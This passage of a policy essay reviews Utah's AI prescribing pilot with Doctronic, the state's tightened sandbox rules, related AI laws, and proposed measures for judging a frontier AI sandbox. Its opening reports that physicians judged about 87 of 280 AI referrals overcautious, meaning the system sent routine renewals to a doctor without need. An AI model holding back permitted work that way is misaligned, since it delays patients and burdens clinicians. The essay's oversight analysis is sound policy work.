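TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state later published from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewal in 720 and passed 280 to a physician. Physicians agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They thought about 87 of the 280 referrals were overcautious.

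The physicians' checks mattered, since about one recommended renewal in eleven needed more information. The figures do not measure how many patients would have been harmed without the checks, because a missing laboratory result is often harmless. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a hurried physician and an AI system can miss the same problem. In its later pilots for new treatments, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before it relaxes the checks. Doctronic's 91% would fall short if the state counted agreement in the same way.

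#### What changed

The state tightened the pilot. Doctronic could originally apply to enter the second phase after 250 renewals in total, little more than one for each drug on its list. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medications now needs 250 renewals. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. The new requirement is still modest, because even if 250 renewals produced no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000.

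The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals, and outside evaluators will vet new ones. The regulator seems to have learned from this, but the pressure to change came at least partly from a public row. The board might have had less influence if it had found out about the pilot only through confidential papers.

Meanwhile the programme grew to include an agreement with Legion Health to renew psychiatric medication, according to the Department of Commerce. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the state announced three more pilots in October 2026, covering prescription renewals, pelvic floor therapy and acne treatment. Unlike Doctronic's system, the acne system can prescribe new medication. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026)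 reports that the state also signed agreements for future tests with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health.

The health law scholar Michelle Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original version received. Utah avoids the simplest form of this by requiring a separate agreement for each product. But within a year the state moved from prescription renewals to new treatments, before anyone had published evidence on how Doctronic's patients fared in the long run.

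#### The laws that followed

The office lists several laws it has supported since its creation. HB 452, passed in 2025, restricts what mental health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. Another 2025 law extended disclosure duties to consumer transactions. In 2026 the state passed laws on deepfakes and on moving personal data between social media platforms, and HB 320 amended the office's duties and the rules for sandbox agreements.

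Only the chatbot law has a clear connection to a sandbox participant. Utah's legislature normally meets from January to early March, so ElizaChat's agreement was at most about three months old when the law passed. Legislators may have learned from the negotiations with the company, but they could not have seen a full year of results. The other laws may have come more from the office's general policy work, which it could have done without a sandbox.

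HB 286, the bill most relevant to frontier developers, would have required major AI companies to write safety and child protection plans and to protect employees who raise concerns. It failed without reaching a final vote after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed", according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). None of the sandbox's pilots tested a frontier developer's own model, so the office had little evidence of its own to contribute to the debate over the bill.

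Utah has therefore done fairly well at helping firms and has learned how to run its pilots better. It is too early to say whether patients are safer. The office publishes its agreements, including the full list of permitted drugs, which let critics find weak points. A frontier sandbox would have to keep much of the equivalent material secret, so it would need reviewers inside the process to do what the medical board did from outside.

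### Measures for a frontier sandbox

An authority that wants early warning could judge its sandbox by a few measures and decide on them before the first test.

| Measure | What to record | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Months of warning | When officials learned of a capability, and when the public could first use it | Officials learn at the launch, or too late for anyone to prepare |
| Missed capabilities | Important capabilities of released models that the sandbox had not revealed | The biggest surprises come from models that officials had already tested |
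| Decisions changed | Each rule, warning or defence that changed, and the finding behind it | Reports accumulate but nobody cites them in a decision |
| Leaks | Confirmed leaks, near misses and the number of people with access | Secret test questions turn up in training data, or the access list keeps growing |
| Leading developers taking part | Their share of a list fixed in advance, and how early each brings in its models | The leader stays out, or companies bring only finished products |
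| Harm from testing | Incidents that affected people outside the test | Victims hear about an incident from the press |

An average warning time can hide a case in which officials had no warning. If officials learn of one capability six months before release, another two months before, and a third one month after, the average is 2.3 months, but the third capability may be the one that attackers used. The authority should report each case separately. It should also subtract the time that people need to respond, since two months' notice leaves hospitals exposed if they take four months to replace vulnerable software.

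Officials and the public may be warned at different times, as they were with GPT-6.2 Astra, so an evaluator should record both dates. The evaluator should also record false alarms, because otherwise an authority could score well by warning about everything.

Counting changed rules could tempt officials to change rules just to raise the count, when sometimes they should leave a rule alone. A test that shows an expensive safeguard is unnecessary, or confirms that an existing one works, should count as a success if officials would otherwise have acted differently. This would be easier to judge if the authority wrote a short note before each test stating what it planned to do without the result.

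A record with no leaks is hard to interpret, because a competitor that obtains a secret will not announce it. The authority can give each reader a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy reveals its source. It can also check whether new models do notably better on secret test questions than on fresh ones of similar difficulty, which would suggest that the secret questions had leaked. There may also be no leaks because the developers disclosed nothing worth stealing, so an evaluator should read this measure alongside the months of warning.

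The authority should interpret participation with similar care. CAISI has agreements with a high share of the leading developers, but a signed agreement does not show whether a company hands over its strongest model or how long before release it does so. The authority should also ask companies that stay out why they do so and record their answers.

Someone outside the authority should judge the sandbox, since the authority has a strong incentive to present its own scheme as a success. An auditor with security clearance could check the dates and the reasons for each decision, and publish totals that do not identify any company. The authority should also say in advance what would make it close the sandbox. Two years without a useful warning or a changed decision would be a reasonable limit, because developers would have risked a leak all that time without any benefit.
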